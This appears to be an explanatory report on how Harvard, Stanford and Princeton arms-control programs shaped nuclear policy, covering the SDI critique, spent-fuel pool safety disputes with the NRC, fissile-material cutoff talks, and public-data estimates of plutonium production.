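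Other causes probably contributed. A Russian missile expert wrote in 1994 that the warheads became dangerous after their permitted life of 12 years, so Ukraine would eventually have asked Russia to take them. Critics objected to what the program later became, but the libertarian Cato Institute, in a paper attacking the act, wrote that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the original emergency effort. Russia withdrew from the program in 2012, although some cooperation continued, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

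### Managing the Atom

The center's later work on nuclear materials came mainly from its Project on Managing the Atom. John Holdren, a physicist who was advising President Clinton, joined the Kennedy School in 1996 and then persuaded Matthew Bunn, a White House staff member, to come to Harvard and work on the new project. The last warheads left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in 1996, so the project started too late to have helped remove them, as some accounts say it did. If anyone at the center deserves a share of the credit, it is Carter and the others who worked on the 1991 study and the program that followed.

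MacArthur's grants to the project totaled about $20.4 million between 1987 and 2021. The project did not exist in 1987, so this figure must include money for earlier work at the center. One of the larger grants, $2.48 million, was meant to support training as well as research, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Awards $13.4 Million to Study and Support Enhanced Nuclear Security* (2012).

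Bunn and Holdren had worked together in government on a classified study of poorly protected nuclear material. At Harvard, Bunn continued the work publicly in a series of reports called *Securing the Bomb*. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made officials more willing to listen to warnings that terrorists might steal enough material for a crude bomb. Bunn proposed a program to find poorly guarded highly enriched uranium and plutonium around the world and protect or remove it, which became the Global Threat Reduction Initiative. Governments secured or removed more than four tons of material and converted many civilian facilities to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. The United States spent as much as $500 million a year on this for more than a decade.

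This account of Bunn's influence comes from the Kennedy School, his employer, and may understate how much officials contributed. But it shows how the center's former members could help advance its ideas. Bunn sent suggestions to the host governments of the nuclear security summits that Obama began in 2010. At the White House he worked with Holgate, who led the planning, and Gary Samore, who had earned his doctorate at Harvard. The first summit adopted a four-year effort, which Bunn had suggested, to secure vulnerable material. Samore came to the center in 2013 and was the lead author of its guide to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Congressional staff used the guide during the debate over the deal.

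### Nuclear work in 2026

The Belfer Center now has more than 150 resident scholars, and nuclear weapons are one subject among many. Bunn still directs Managing the Atom. Faculty and fellows advise current and former senior officials. The center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities* lists nuclear escalation among the risks that intensified this work.

Meghan O'Sullivan, the center's director and a former deputy national security adviser to President George W. Bush, co-chairs a task force on nuclear proliferation with Ernest Moniz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They started it in November 2024 to study why countries seek nuclear weapons and to propose a nonpartisan American policy. Its members include Bunn and Daniel Poneman, who became Carnesale's research assistant in 1975 as a Harvard undergraduate and later served as deputy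 secretary of energy. Holdren, now a research professor, has been urging the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise it has not made.

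## Stanford: a physicist and a political scientist in charge together

Stanford's center formally opened on May 16, 1983, with two directors, one from the natural sciences and one from the social sciences. The university has kept this arrangement since. The first directors were Sidney Drell, a theoretical physicist at the university's accelerator laboratory, and John Lewis, a political scientist who studied China. Drell had advised the government since 1960 as an original member of JASON. Lewis had come from Cornell in 1968, after Stanford's president telephoned and asked him to "build centers."

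CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) gives the official reason for the rule, which is that solving the hardest security problems takes scholars with different training and strengths. The directors' work shows the rule's practical uses more clearly.

Having a director from each field gave both physicists and political scientists an advocate in hiring. A political science department is poorly placed to judge a physicist's work on missiles, and physics departments rarely hire people for policy analysis. Drell pressed the university to give regular faculty posts to the Soviet specialist Coit Blacker and the physicists Sally Ride and Theodore Postol, according to Gloria Duffy, a fellow in the early 1980s who spoke at the center's anniversary party in 2009.

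Lewis had recruited William Perry more casually. In about 1980 Perry, then a Pentagon official, was preparing to lead the first American military delegation to China and found that nobody in the Defense Department knew much about the modern country. A State Department official sent him to Lewis, and the two men spent an evening talking about China. A year later Perry, who had left the government, stopped by to thank him. Lewis walked him down the hall to an empty room and told him it was his office.

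People from different disciplines also seem to have mixed day to day at the center. Lynn Eden, who studied military organizations, first visited while she was a fellow at Harvard's center, where she had spent time only with other fellows. At Stanford, Postol took her to lunch with Herbert Abrams, an eminent professor from the medical school, and the lack of hierarchy surprised her.

Drell also gave the center credibility on technical questions. Supporters of a weapons program could tell critics that seeing the secret evidence would change their minds. In a 1987 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Drell called this "a well-known ploy" that was sometimes justified but often abused. It was hard to use against him because he had read classified studies of the missile defense program he was criticizing. Lewis could speak with similar authority about China, as could his successor,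 David Holloway, about the Soviet Union.

### The fellowship for mid-career scientists

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation gave the center a grant to bring in mid-career scientists. The first fellows probably arrived in 1984, since Spangenburg described the program as three years old in 1987. Fellows did not need a background in arms control. Benoit Morel came from particle theory, and Ride, a physicist and astronaut, was due to join in October 1987 after leaving NASA.

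An established physicist would cost more than the younger fellows Harvard had started with and would have fewer working years left, but could already judge a technical argument and had a reputation to draw on. According to CISAC, its fellowships now last an academic year. Eden's two stays as a fellow in the late 1980s were about that long, so the science fellows probably stayed about as long.

Fellows studied new weapons technology and its consequences for defense and arms control policy. Postol, who helped build the program, had also moved from scientific research to weapons policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he had studied the structure of liquids and solids at Argonne National Laboratory, then analyzed ways of basing the MX missile for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and advised the head of the Navy.

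Drell hoped to recruit both consultants, who need the trust of officials, and critics, who need an income that does not depend on the government. He managed to be both himself, but he had begun advising more than 20 years earlier. Fellows who were not changing careers could still serve his purpose by returning to their laboratories and advising part time, as most of the older advisers had done.

The MacArthur Foundation soon added to the center's income. It gave Stanford, Harvard and MIT $250,000 each a year for three years, to spend largely as they liked, according to Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control*. In the same round of grants, the foundation paid the Brookings Institution to study how best to expand interdisciplinary work on security.

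### The study of Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, less than eight weeks before the center opened, President Reagan called for research on a defense that could make nuclear missiles obsolete. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." *Star Wars* (Caldwell, 1985), a review written at the State Department's training institute, described a layered defense. Some weapons would attack missiles during the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. Others would attack the warheads during about 20 minutes of flight through space, or in the last two or three minutes before they landed. The proposed weapons included lasers, particle beams and small rockets, many of them based in orbit. The administration expected to spend about $26 billion on research in the first six years.

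The center's main response was *The Reagan Strategic Defense Initiative*, a report by Drell, Farley and Holloway (1984). Drell was the only physicist of the three. Philip Farley was a former arms control official, and Holloway was a specialist on Soviet defense policy. Their training suggests what each contributed, though they may not have divided the work strictly by discipline.

The technical case depended heavily on the boost phase. A rising missile still carries all its warheads, so one hit can destroy several of them. Once they separate, possibly with many decoys, the defense has far more objects to track and shoot. The Soviet Union could respond by building missiles that burned faster. Critics thought the boost phase could be as short as 50 seconds and end inside the atmosphere, where space-based lasers and particle beams could not reach. The Stanford study applied this argument to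 the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, and argued that fast-burning missiles could defeat it even if it worked far better than anyone had yet achieved.

Supporters replied that a useful defense did not have to be perfect. If each of three layers stopped 80 percent of the warheads that reached it, only 0.8 percent would get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 80 warheads in an attack of 10,000. An attacker could not then count on destroying America's missiles on the ground. But without the boost-phase layer, 4 percent would get through, or 400 warheads, even if the other two layers worked just as well against many more targets.

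Drell thought nuclear weapons had changed what counts as a successful defense. In the Battle of Britain, he said, the Royal Air Force won by shooting down about one German aircraft in ten on each raid. At that rate, an air force has little more than a third of its planes left after ten raids. London could recover from the bombs that fell in the meantime, but no city could recover from a nuclear bomb, so a defense of cities would have to be almost perfect from the first attack.

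Physicists could show that countermeasures were possible, but predicting whether the Soviet Union would build them required knowledge of Soviet policy, which was Holloway's subject. The abridged version of the study, *Preserving the ABM treaty*, predicted that the Soviet response would depend on how Soviet leaders thought SDI affected their security. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had tightly limited U.S. and Soviet missile defenses. It allowed research but prohibited developing, testing or deploying defenses in space.

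*The Reagan Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that strategic stability would suffer if both sides added offensive weapons while developing defenses. It also argued that allies in Europe and Asia might doubt that a shielded America would still risk war for them, and might start new nuclear programs of their own. The *Foreign Affairs* review found that the study's technical sections confirmed other reports and that its main value was in this political analysis. By that judgment, Drell's co-authors contributed most of what was new, but their political argument depended on his physics, because the Soviet response would have mattered much less if the shield could not be defeated cheaply.

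Drell, the physicist, also made political arguments. He warned that even an imperfect missile defense might tempt the country that had it to strike first in a crisis. He recalled advising the government in the 1960s on how to overcome the defense the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The best answer turned out to be putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviets did the same, and he estimated that the world ended up with four or five times as many warheads.

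Drell, one of the center's directors, and his co-authors recommended continuing missile defense research within the treaty at about the same cost as before. In October 1984 the center held a workshop on what research the United States should do over the next five to ten years. The participants reached a consensus in favor of a limited program within the treaty, but their report, *Strategic Missile Defense*, noted that some of them did not accept all of the first study's conclusions.

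### Whether the study helped end the program

In her 2009 speech, Duffy said that the center's work on SDI "became the basis for the eventual cancellation of that program." She had some reason to think so, because the center's critics of SDI had reached the right audience. Caldwell named the center, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the Office of Technology Assessment as SDI's three most outspoken scientific critics.

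Supporters of the program also responded to Drell. A White House file from the Reagan Library (2025) includes a text disputing his estimate that the Soviets would build 100,000 warheads to overwhelm a defense. According to the text, if the defense was 80 percent effective, building enough missiles to preserve the Soviet strike force would take 26 percent of the country's economic output every year for five years. An attacker would need five times as many missiles to get the same number of warheads through such a defense. But this calculation assumes that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles, while critics argued that they could use cheaper methods, such as decoys.

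The underlying dispute was over whether the defense would cost more than the means of defeating it. Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms control adviser, had proposed two tests. A defense had to be able to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than the attacker would spend to offset the addition. Drell said in 1987 that no plan for early deployment met either test. Space-based rockets, for example, would have to be at least 20 times lighter to make sense.

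The Stanford study was also just one of many sources of these arguments. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, by Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) in *Scientific American*, argued that SDI was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985) reported that more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had appealed to both superpowers to give up such defenses.

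In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether beam weapons could work in a missile defense. The panel included scientists from government laboratories and had full access to classified information. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Holmes objected that the physicists had not seriously considered simpler weapons, such as interceptor rockets, that might be ready sooner.

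Drell was president of the society during that study. He had also served on the review panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's report, so he had ties to two of the three leading critics on Caldwell's list. His influence is hard to separate from the center's, and he would probably have had much of it without the center.

Spending also kept rising while the critics made their case. Congress cut the administration's request for 1985 from $1.777 billion to $1.4 billion, according to an official SDI report from the Reagan Library (2025). By 1987, Drell said, the program was spending about $3.9 billion a year, more than he thought it could use wisely. Political support collapsed only as the Cold War ended, according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic Defense Initiative* (2019). In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI organization and redirected it toward defenses against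 shorter-range missiles. Its successor became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002.

Duffy worked at the Pentagon under Aspin and Perry in the Clinton years, so people from the center could have carried its analysis into the new administration. But the end of the Cold War better explains the timing, and many other scientists had made the technical case. Elsewhere in her speech, Duffy claimed more modestly, and more plausibly, that the center's work had laid a foundation that officials could use once the politics changed.

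### Perry's judgment and the center in 2026

Drell was co-director until 1989, according to the biographical note *Sidney D. Drell*, and Perry succeeded him as the director from the sciences. Perry returned to Stanford after serving as secretary of defense. At the 2009 party he praised the center's mixture of political and physical scientists, which he said he saw nowhere else in the world, but he added, "I don't think we do it well enough." He thought the center had the right mixture of people but not yet the right process for making the best use of them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who was then co-director, agreed that the interdisciplinary work could improve.

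Perry's criticism is more convincing because he made it at an anniversary party, where most speeches are complimentary, and because he had helped run the center. He may have had in mind the kind of experience that Arseny Berezin, a physicist from Leningrad who came as a fellow in 1989, described in a memoir. Berezin wrote that the center gave him an office and a computer, taught him to use the coffee machine and then left him to himself. When Holloway read the passage aloud at the party, Lewis joked that Berezin was a good fiction writer, so the account is weak evidence of how the center treated its fellows in general.

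The report on SDI shows that a physicist and a specialist on Soviet policy could write together at Stanford. A count of the papers that fellows from the two fields wrote together would better test whether such collaboration was usual.

Sometimes one person combined the two kinds of work. In 2005 Jessica McLaughlin, an engineering undergraduate, wrote a thesis at the center on a statistical model for updating intelligence judgments as new evidence arrives, using the Iraq war as her case. Her adviser was Michael May, the former weapons laboratory director.

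The center still has its two-director rule, but it has had trouble keeping both posts filled. Sagan and the geologist Rodney Ewing led it together from 2021 until Ewing died in 2024. The science post appears to have stayed empty for about two years after that. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, replaced Sagan on September 16, 2026. In November Stanford chose Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor who works on AI safety, to join him as co-director on January 1, 2027, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026).

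Kochenderfer's earlier research led to a system that warns pilots of possible midair collisions. He wants to study how the international cooperation and shared standards that made aviation and nuclear technology safer might apply to AI. As a Stanford undergraduate, he took Sagan's course on international security, the successor to the one Lewis and his colleagues started in 1970.

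## Princeton: research on the materials that make nuclear weapons possible

Princeton's program concentrated on fissile material, while Harvard's and Stanford's best-known studies dealt with weapons and the governments that control them. A group cannot build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, however well it understands the physics. Neither material occurs in nature in useful amounts, so a government has to make them in large, expensive plants. The Manhattan Project put more money and people into enriching uranium in Tennessee than into anything else, including designing the bombs.

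### The fissile-material approach

Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, who founded the program, and Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian, who now direct it, set out this approach in their 2014 book *Unmaking the Bomb*. In a 2015 summary for *Physics and Society*, an American Physical Society newsletter, they estimated that the world had about 1,845 tons of the two materials, enough for about 200,000 simple weapons. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium. There were about 10,000 operational warheads at the time, so governments could have dismantled all of them and still had the material to build many more. The group concluded that disarmament would be hard to reverse only if governments also got rid of the material.

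A production cutoff would stop governments from making more fissile material for weapons, and international inspectors would monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants to verify compliance. This would limit the size of each country's arsenal. The United States first proposed a cutoff in the 1950s, when it would have preserved an American lead over the Soviet Union, but the proposal failed. A cutoff would not reduce existing stocks, so the Princeton group also wanted inspectors to monitor material that governments had declared surplus. The group's most ambitious version would ban the production and use of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium for any purpose, including as fuel.

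Ending reprocessing would leave plutonium inside used reactor fuel, where radiation protects it. Workers can process used fuel only by remote control, behind thick concrete, but they can handle separated plutonium in a sealed glove box. Governments started civilian reprocessing mainly to supply breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume. By the group's count, governments spent more than $100 billion on breeders over five decades and mostly failed to make them commercial. France, Japan, Russia and Britain nevertheless kept separating plutonium, and by the end of 2013 they had 260 tons of it in civilian stocks, more than remained from all the world's weapons programs.

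Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, while most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium to 30 countries without nuclear weapons. If engineers convert such a reactor to low-enriched fuel, a thief or a government that wants a bomb would have to enrich the fuel further. Matthew Bunn's work at Harvard had the same aim. Highly enriched uranium is fairly easy to dispose of, because a plant can blend it with natural uranium to make ordinary reactor fuel. Russia and the United States had done this with more than 650 tons.

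The nuclear physicist Alexander DeVolpi, writing in the same issue of Physics and Society, thought that von Hippel and others had exaggerated the danger of civilian plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors contains isotopes that give off heat and stray neutrons, and the neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. DeVolpi noted that no nuclear-armed country seems to have put such plutonium in its arsenal. He thought it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could improvise a bomb from it, but accepted that this was possible in theory and that even a one-kiloton explosion would be terrible. His evidence about arsenals mostly concerns militaries, which need weapons that work reliably, whereas a terrorist might be satisfied with one that partly fails.

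### The 2003 paper on spent-fuel pools

A country that gives up reprocessing has to store its used fuel. American utilities kept theirs in deep pools of water next to the reactors. They packed the pools to about five times the density they were designed for because the industry had abandoned reprocessing and Nevada's lawsuits had delayed the planned underground repository at Yucca Mountain.

Gordon Thompson, a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton in 1979–80, spent the next two decades arguing about these pools with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. Von Hippel ran into him at a meeting in 2002, decided that he "was onto something important" and brought together a group of eight to write a paper, as Von Hippel and Kurokawa recount. Two others in the group had also been postdoctoral fellows at Princeton. The program takes only one or two fellows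 at a time and trains them for about two years by writing papers with them. These collaborations often continue after the fellows leave.

*Reducing the Hazards from Stored Spent Power-Reactor Fuel in the United States*, by Alvarez, Beyea and colleagues, appeared in 2003 in *Science & Global Security*, a peer-reviewed journal that Feiveson and von Hippel founded in 1989 to discuss the technical basis of arms control. Princeton's program hosts and edits the journal, according to Mian and von Hippel, so publication there gave the paper less independent support than publication in another journal would have.

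Used fuel gives off heat for years as its radioactive contents decay. After four months of cooling, it still produces about 20 kilowatts per ton. If an accident or an attack drained its storage pool, this fuel could reach about 1,000°C within a few hours, hot enough for its zirconium casing to catch fire. The fire would release cesium-137, the isotope that forced about 100,000 people to leave their homes after Chernobyl. A reactor sits inside a thick steel and concrete containment, but the building over a pool may have walls and a roof of sheet metal.

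The authors proposed moving all fuel that had cooled for more than five years into dry casks, which need no water. Utilities could then space out the remaining fuel so that air would cool it even if the pool drained. The authors estimated the cost at $3.5 billion to $7 billion. They could not estimate the chance of a terrorist attack, so they calculated how likely one would have to be for the casks to be worth the money. The threshold was 0.7 percent over 30 years if an attack released all of a pool's cesium, or about 5 percent if it released a tenth.

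Robert Alvarez, the paper's first-named author and the group's publicist, took it to The New York Times, and the authors briefed a packed room of congressional staff at the Capitol. Cask manufacturers had their own reasons to like the proposal, and their lobbyists took the paper to key committees.

### The regulator's reply and the Academy's study

In August 2003 the NRC published a fact sheet concluding that the paper's case was unproven. According to the NRC staff, the authors had given no reason to believe an attack was as likely as their break-even figures required. The staff thought the authors had relied on earlier estimates of the radioactive release that were probably about ten times too high. The staff also said that the authors had taken the cost of contamination from a study of an unusually populous site, which inflated the damage estimate by a factor of five to ten. The casks,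 in the staff's view, would cost at least twice as much as the authors had estimated.

The NRC considered the pools safe. They had thick walls of reinforced concrete with steel liners, many were below ground level or behind other structures, and armed guards protected them. Used fuel gives off far less heat than an operating reactor, so operators would usually have time to restore the water. The staff also found a misleading example in the paper, which stated that burning jet fuel could release enough heat to boil away 500 tons of water. This would happen only if all the heat went into the pool, and even then the remaining water would cover the fuel well.

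Anyone could check the objections about the populous site and the jet fuel, and both were strong. The NRC's answer on aircraft attacks was harder to assess because it cited new calculations whose results were secret. They showed that an engine was far less likely to break through a pool wall than earlier studies had assumed. Many of the figures the staff criticized came from the NRC's own earlier studies, which it now described as deliberately pessimistic.

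Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to settle the matter. The NRC classified the Academy's report, and a censored version came out only in 2006, after long negotiations. By von Hippel's account, the Academy's committee found that terrorists could cause a pool fire and recommended that the NRC study each plant's weaknesses before deciding whether to move the fuel. The finding supported the paper's claim that the danger was real, but the committee did not endorse the paper's remedy for every plant.

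### Fukushima and the price of a fire

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later, hydrogen exploded in the reactor 4 building. The reactor held no fuel because workers had moved it all to the pool upstairs. Von Hippel and the NRC's staff concluded that the water had drained from the pool and the fuel was burning, because they could think of no other source of hydrogen. "We were wrong," von Hippel said later. The hydrogen had leaked in from reactor 3 through a shared exhaust system. During the roughly two weeks that American experts believed the fuel was burning, the NRC's chairman advised Americans to stay at least 80 kilometers from the plant. About 2 million people lived within that distance. Japan had evacuated only the area within 20 kilometers.

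Defenders of the pools found the outcome reassuring. *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don't Believe Skeptics*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a statement that inspectors found the pools intact and the fuel casings undamaged. But the water in pool 4 had been evaporating for a month before anyone put a camera above it. Von Hippel and Kurokawa describe how the water dropped from seven meters above the fuel to two. The plant's owner later worked out that the fuel had stayed covered only because water leaked in from the space above the reactor, which was full because maintenance was running late. Both sides have a point, since the pool withstood a severe earthquake but luck helped keep the fuel covered.

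The accident frightened the NRC's staff into reconsidering the 2003 proposal. They estimated in 2013 that a fire at an average site would cause $125 billion in damage and that moving the older fuel could cut the radioactive release by 99 percent, according to Princeton SPIA's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Greatly Underestimate Potential for Nuclear Disaster* (2017). But they thought a fire was so unlikely that the damage avoided, multiplied by the chance of a fire, came to only $7 million per pool. The casks would cost $50 million per pool, so the proposal failed the cost-benefit test.

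Von Hippel objected that the staff had counted no damage more than 50 miles from the plant, although smoke from a large fire could travel much farther. He also objected to their assumption that cleanup crews could reduce contamination by a factor of 15 within a year, so that nearly everyone could go home. In built-up areas around Fukushima, crews had achieved a factor of only three after five years. When consultants for New York State asked where the assumption came from, neither the NRC nor the owner of a nuclear plant near New York City could explain its technical basis.

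He found another problem after New York's attorney general forced the NRC to publish its computer code. In the code, people were relocated only when contamination reached three times the level the Environmental Protection Agency recommended. The NRC staff reasoned that people spend most of their time indoors, where radiation is lower, but Japan and the Soviet Union had not made that allowance.

Von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017) changed these assumptions in *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* and put the avoidable losses at about $2 trillion. By rough arithmetic, a $7 million benefit from avoiding $125 billion in damage implies a chance of a fire of about one in 18,000 per pool. If the damage is $125 billion, spending $50 million makes sense only when the chance is above one in 2,500. If the damage is $2 trillion, that threshold falls to one in 40,000, so the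 NRC's own probability would justify the casks. By von Hippel's figures, the benefit rises to about $100 million per pool.

That is only twice the cost, and von Hippel accepted that the true figure would vary widely from site to site. With the chance of a fire so uncertain, a factor of two is too small to show that the casks are worth buying, but it undermines the NRC's conclusion that the proposal clearly failed. The calculation also left out terrorism, the original reason for the paper. NRC staff told von Hippel that they had no adequate basis for estimating that risk and had therefore assumed it was zero. The NRC dealt with terrorism through separate security rules, but leaving it out of the calculation still made the casks look less valuable than they were.

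Von Hippel learned much of this while serving on a second Academy study, which Congress requested after Fukushima. The first study had excluded him because he had co-written the paper under review. The second included both him and Jan Beyea, another of the paper's eight authors, so it was less independent of their work.

The NRC never required utilities to move the fuel. Von Hippel blamed "regulatory capture," in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. His main evidence was a memoir by Senator Pete Domenici, who boasted of threatening in 1998 to cut 700 NRC jobs after utilities complained of strict enforcement. The agency's chair soon promised to base its rules on calculations of risk. Drawing on his own years in physics, von Hippel also suggested that people look less hard for mistakes when a calculation gives the answer they expect. This explanation is compatible with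 the first and does not require bad faith at the NRC.

Allison Macfarlane, one of the eight authors, became the NRC's chair in 2012. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended another safety measure that von Hippel and Beyea had proposed in 1982, filtered vents for certain reactors, although it too had failed a cost-benefit test. Nineteen members of the House committee that oversees the NRC objected that regulators should not give up technical rigor for "subjective, qualitative factors." They argued that firm technical grounds gave the public and the industry confidence that new requirements were justified. The commissioners rejected the vents by three votes to two, even though Macfarlane voted for them.

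### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

Von Hippel also argued for dry casks when President George W. Bush's administration wanted to bring reprocessing back to the United States. The government had promised that in 1998 it would start taking used fuel from the utilities. When it failed to, courts made it pay for the utilities' casks, at about $400 million a year. AREVA, the French reprocessing company, told the administration and key congressional committees that reprocessing would be cheaper.

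In 2006 Bush announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a plan for an internationally managed system that would reuse nuclear fuel, leave less waste and make it harder for countries to divert material to weapons. Supporters presented it as a solution to the used fuel piling up at reactors while the repository was stalled. Communities near the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government had once made plutonium for weapons, hoped for a commercial plant. DeVolpi, defending reprocessing more generally, argued that President Carter's earlier ban had probably done little to slow it in other countries. He noted that by 2015 fuel containing recycled plutonium made up almost 5 percent of the fuel in power reactors. If he was right about the ban, the United States gave up a source of energy for little gain in security.

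Von Hippel objected that reprocessing would cost far more than casks and would put more plutonium within reach of anyone who wanted a bomb. He gave about 100 briefings on this, mostly to congressional staff and mostly between 2005 and 2008. He worked on the campaign with Edwin Lyman, who had moved from Princeton to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The Union hired a former Republican congressman to help get a meeting with the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee that funded nuclear energy research. Von Hippel considered this meeting decisive. According to him, the two accepted that the administration and AREVA had misled them, and they "stopped supporting the Bush Administration's proposal and it died."

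In a 2007 review of its grants for science and security, the MacArthur Foundation credited Princeton's program and experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University with a sophisticated technical critique. Together with a coalition of advocacy groups, these experts got the administration's budget request for 2007 cut by about a third. Congressional staff and advocates agreed that this would not have been possible without the experts' analysis and personal involvement. The critics had a receptive audience because moderate Republicans as well as Democrats already thought the plan was hasty and likely to encourage proliferation.

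Both accounts come from interested parties. Von Hippel was describing his own campaign, and MacArthur was judging work it had funded, which it called a success story. MacArthur's claim is easier to believe because it is narrower and its reviewers had interviewed policymakers. But a one-third cut left most of the requested money in place, and the review came too early to explain why the program ended. Von Hippel says the plan for a reprocessing plant was already dead when President Obama took office in 2009, and that the new administration had no interest in reviving it. The evidence supports giving the Princeton researchers a substantial share of the credit for the first cut. Their part in the program's end is harder to measure, especially since reprocessing had already failed commercially in the United States and the next administration opposed it.

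### The International Panel on Fissile Materials

During this fight, von Hippel was also trying to organize similar critics abroad. His work with Soviet scientists in the 1980s had convinced him that experts could achieve more with allies in other countries. He found the subject for this effort while giving a talk to ambassadors at the United Nations. He told them, half-jokingly, that eliminating nuclear weapons was easy in principle, because it only required getting rid of about 2,000 tons of material.

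He took the idea to MacArthur with José Goldemberg, a physicist who, as a minister, had helped Brazil's president shut down the country's nuclear weapons program. The International Panel on Fissile Materials first met in The Hague in 2006, and its members came to represent 16 countries. Many had passed through Princeton as visitors or postdoctoral fellows. The panel estimates how much material each country has, using methods that later became a specialty of the program, and its members write reports for debates in their own countries.

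Britain's decision to stop reprocessing is the most promising example of the panel's influence. Martin Forwood, who led a local campaign against the reprocessing complex at Sellafield, wrote the panel's critique of the British program in 2008. Von Hippel cites the decision, which he dates to 2011, when describing how such reports contributed to national debates. The summary of *Unmaking the Bomb* dates it to 2012 and links it to the nuclear utility's refusal to renew its contracts. This suggests that the utility's refusal mattered more than the report, although the report may have made it easier to defend. France and Japan, where panel members wrote similar critiques, had not ended what von Hippel called their "zombie programs" by 2020.

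The panel also drafted a cutoff treaty. In 2006 von Hippel attended the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, as a member of the Dutch delegation. Russia wanted the treaty to cover only uranium enriched above 90 percent and plutonium that was more than 95 percent Pu-239. Von Hippel pointed out that the Hiroshima bomb had used uranium enriched to 80 percent, so a country could have kept making bomb material under the Russian definition. The United States proposed a treaty with no verification. Arend Meerburg, a retired Dutch ambassador with a physics background, then led the panel's work on an alternative, which the Netherlands and Japan submitted to the conference in 2009.

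### The cutoff talks in 2026

Formal negotiations have still not begun, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, and governments disagree about whether a treaty should cover existing stocks. Pakistan said at the United Nations in 2025 that a treaty that stopped future production but left existing stocks alone would be a "non-starter," because it would make current inequalities permanent and do nothing for disarmament. The Princeton group had written ten years earlier that Pakistan was stalling to gain time to build up its own stock. Both explanations could be true, because a country that fears a permanent disadvantage has a reason to keep producing.

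China is another obstacle. *STRAT VIEW 2026* (2026), published by the Pakistani think tank CISS, reports that the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament said China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The United States also predicted that China might match the American arsenal within four or five years. A government expanding its arsenal that quickly would have little reason to accept a cutoff.

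Wider diplomacy has not helped. On May 22, 2026, a four-week conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a dispute between the United States and Iran was a major reason. In August, Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament for the last part of its 2026 session. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, blamed the forum's long impasse on disagreement among its members rather than on its rules, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

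## Estimating secret weapons programs from public data

Any limit on fissile material has to start from an estimate of how much exists. In the early 1980s neither superpower had published its total, so Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi estimated both from public data on reactors, uranium purchases and radioactive gas in the air. The United States declassified its figures a decade later, so the American estimates can now be checked against official figures.

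### Plutonium from heat

Splitting uranium atoms in a reactor releases heat, and it also turns some of the remaining uranium into plutonium. An analyst who knows how much heat a reactor has produced can therefore estimate how much plutonium it has made. Fissioning about one gram of uranium-235 gives roughly one megawatt of heat for one day. The group's article, Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985), put the yield at about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each gram fissioned. This gives a simple rule:

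plutonium in grams ≈ thermal power in megawatts × days at full power × 0.9

A reactor with a thermal power, or heat output, of 40 megawatts that runs for 250 days a year produces 10,000 megawatt-days of heat and about 9 kilograms of plutonium annually. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, so this reactor makes slightly more than one a year.

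Because the rule multiplies its inputs, a percentage error in the number of days produces the same percentage error in the answer. If the reactor ran for 200 days, 20 percent fewer than assumed, it made 7.2 kilograms, which is below the agency's threshold. If it ran for 300 days, it made 10.8 kilograms. The reactor crosses the threshold at about 222 days. Errors that vary from year to year partly cancel, but an analyst who overestimates by 50 days every year for 20 years will overestimate the total by 36 kilograms, more than four significant quantities. Errors in different inputs also compound. If the power and the days are both 10 percent too high, the answer is 21 percent too high.

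The first Soviet production reactor is a test of the rule. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* put its average power in the early 1950s at about 180 megawatts, with 94 full-power days in each 103-day cycle, or about 333 days a year. The rule gives 54 kilograms a year. The panel's more detailed calculation gave 58, so the rule's estimate was about 7 percent low.

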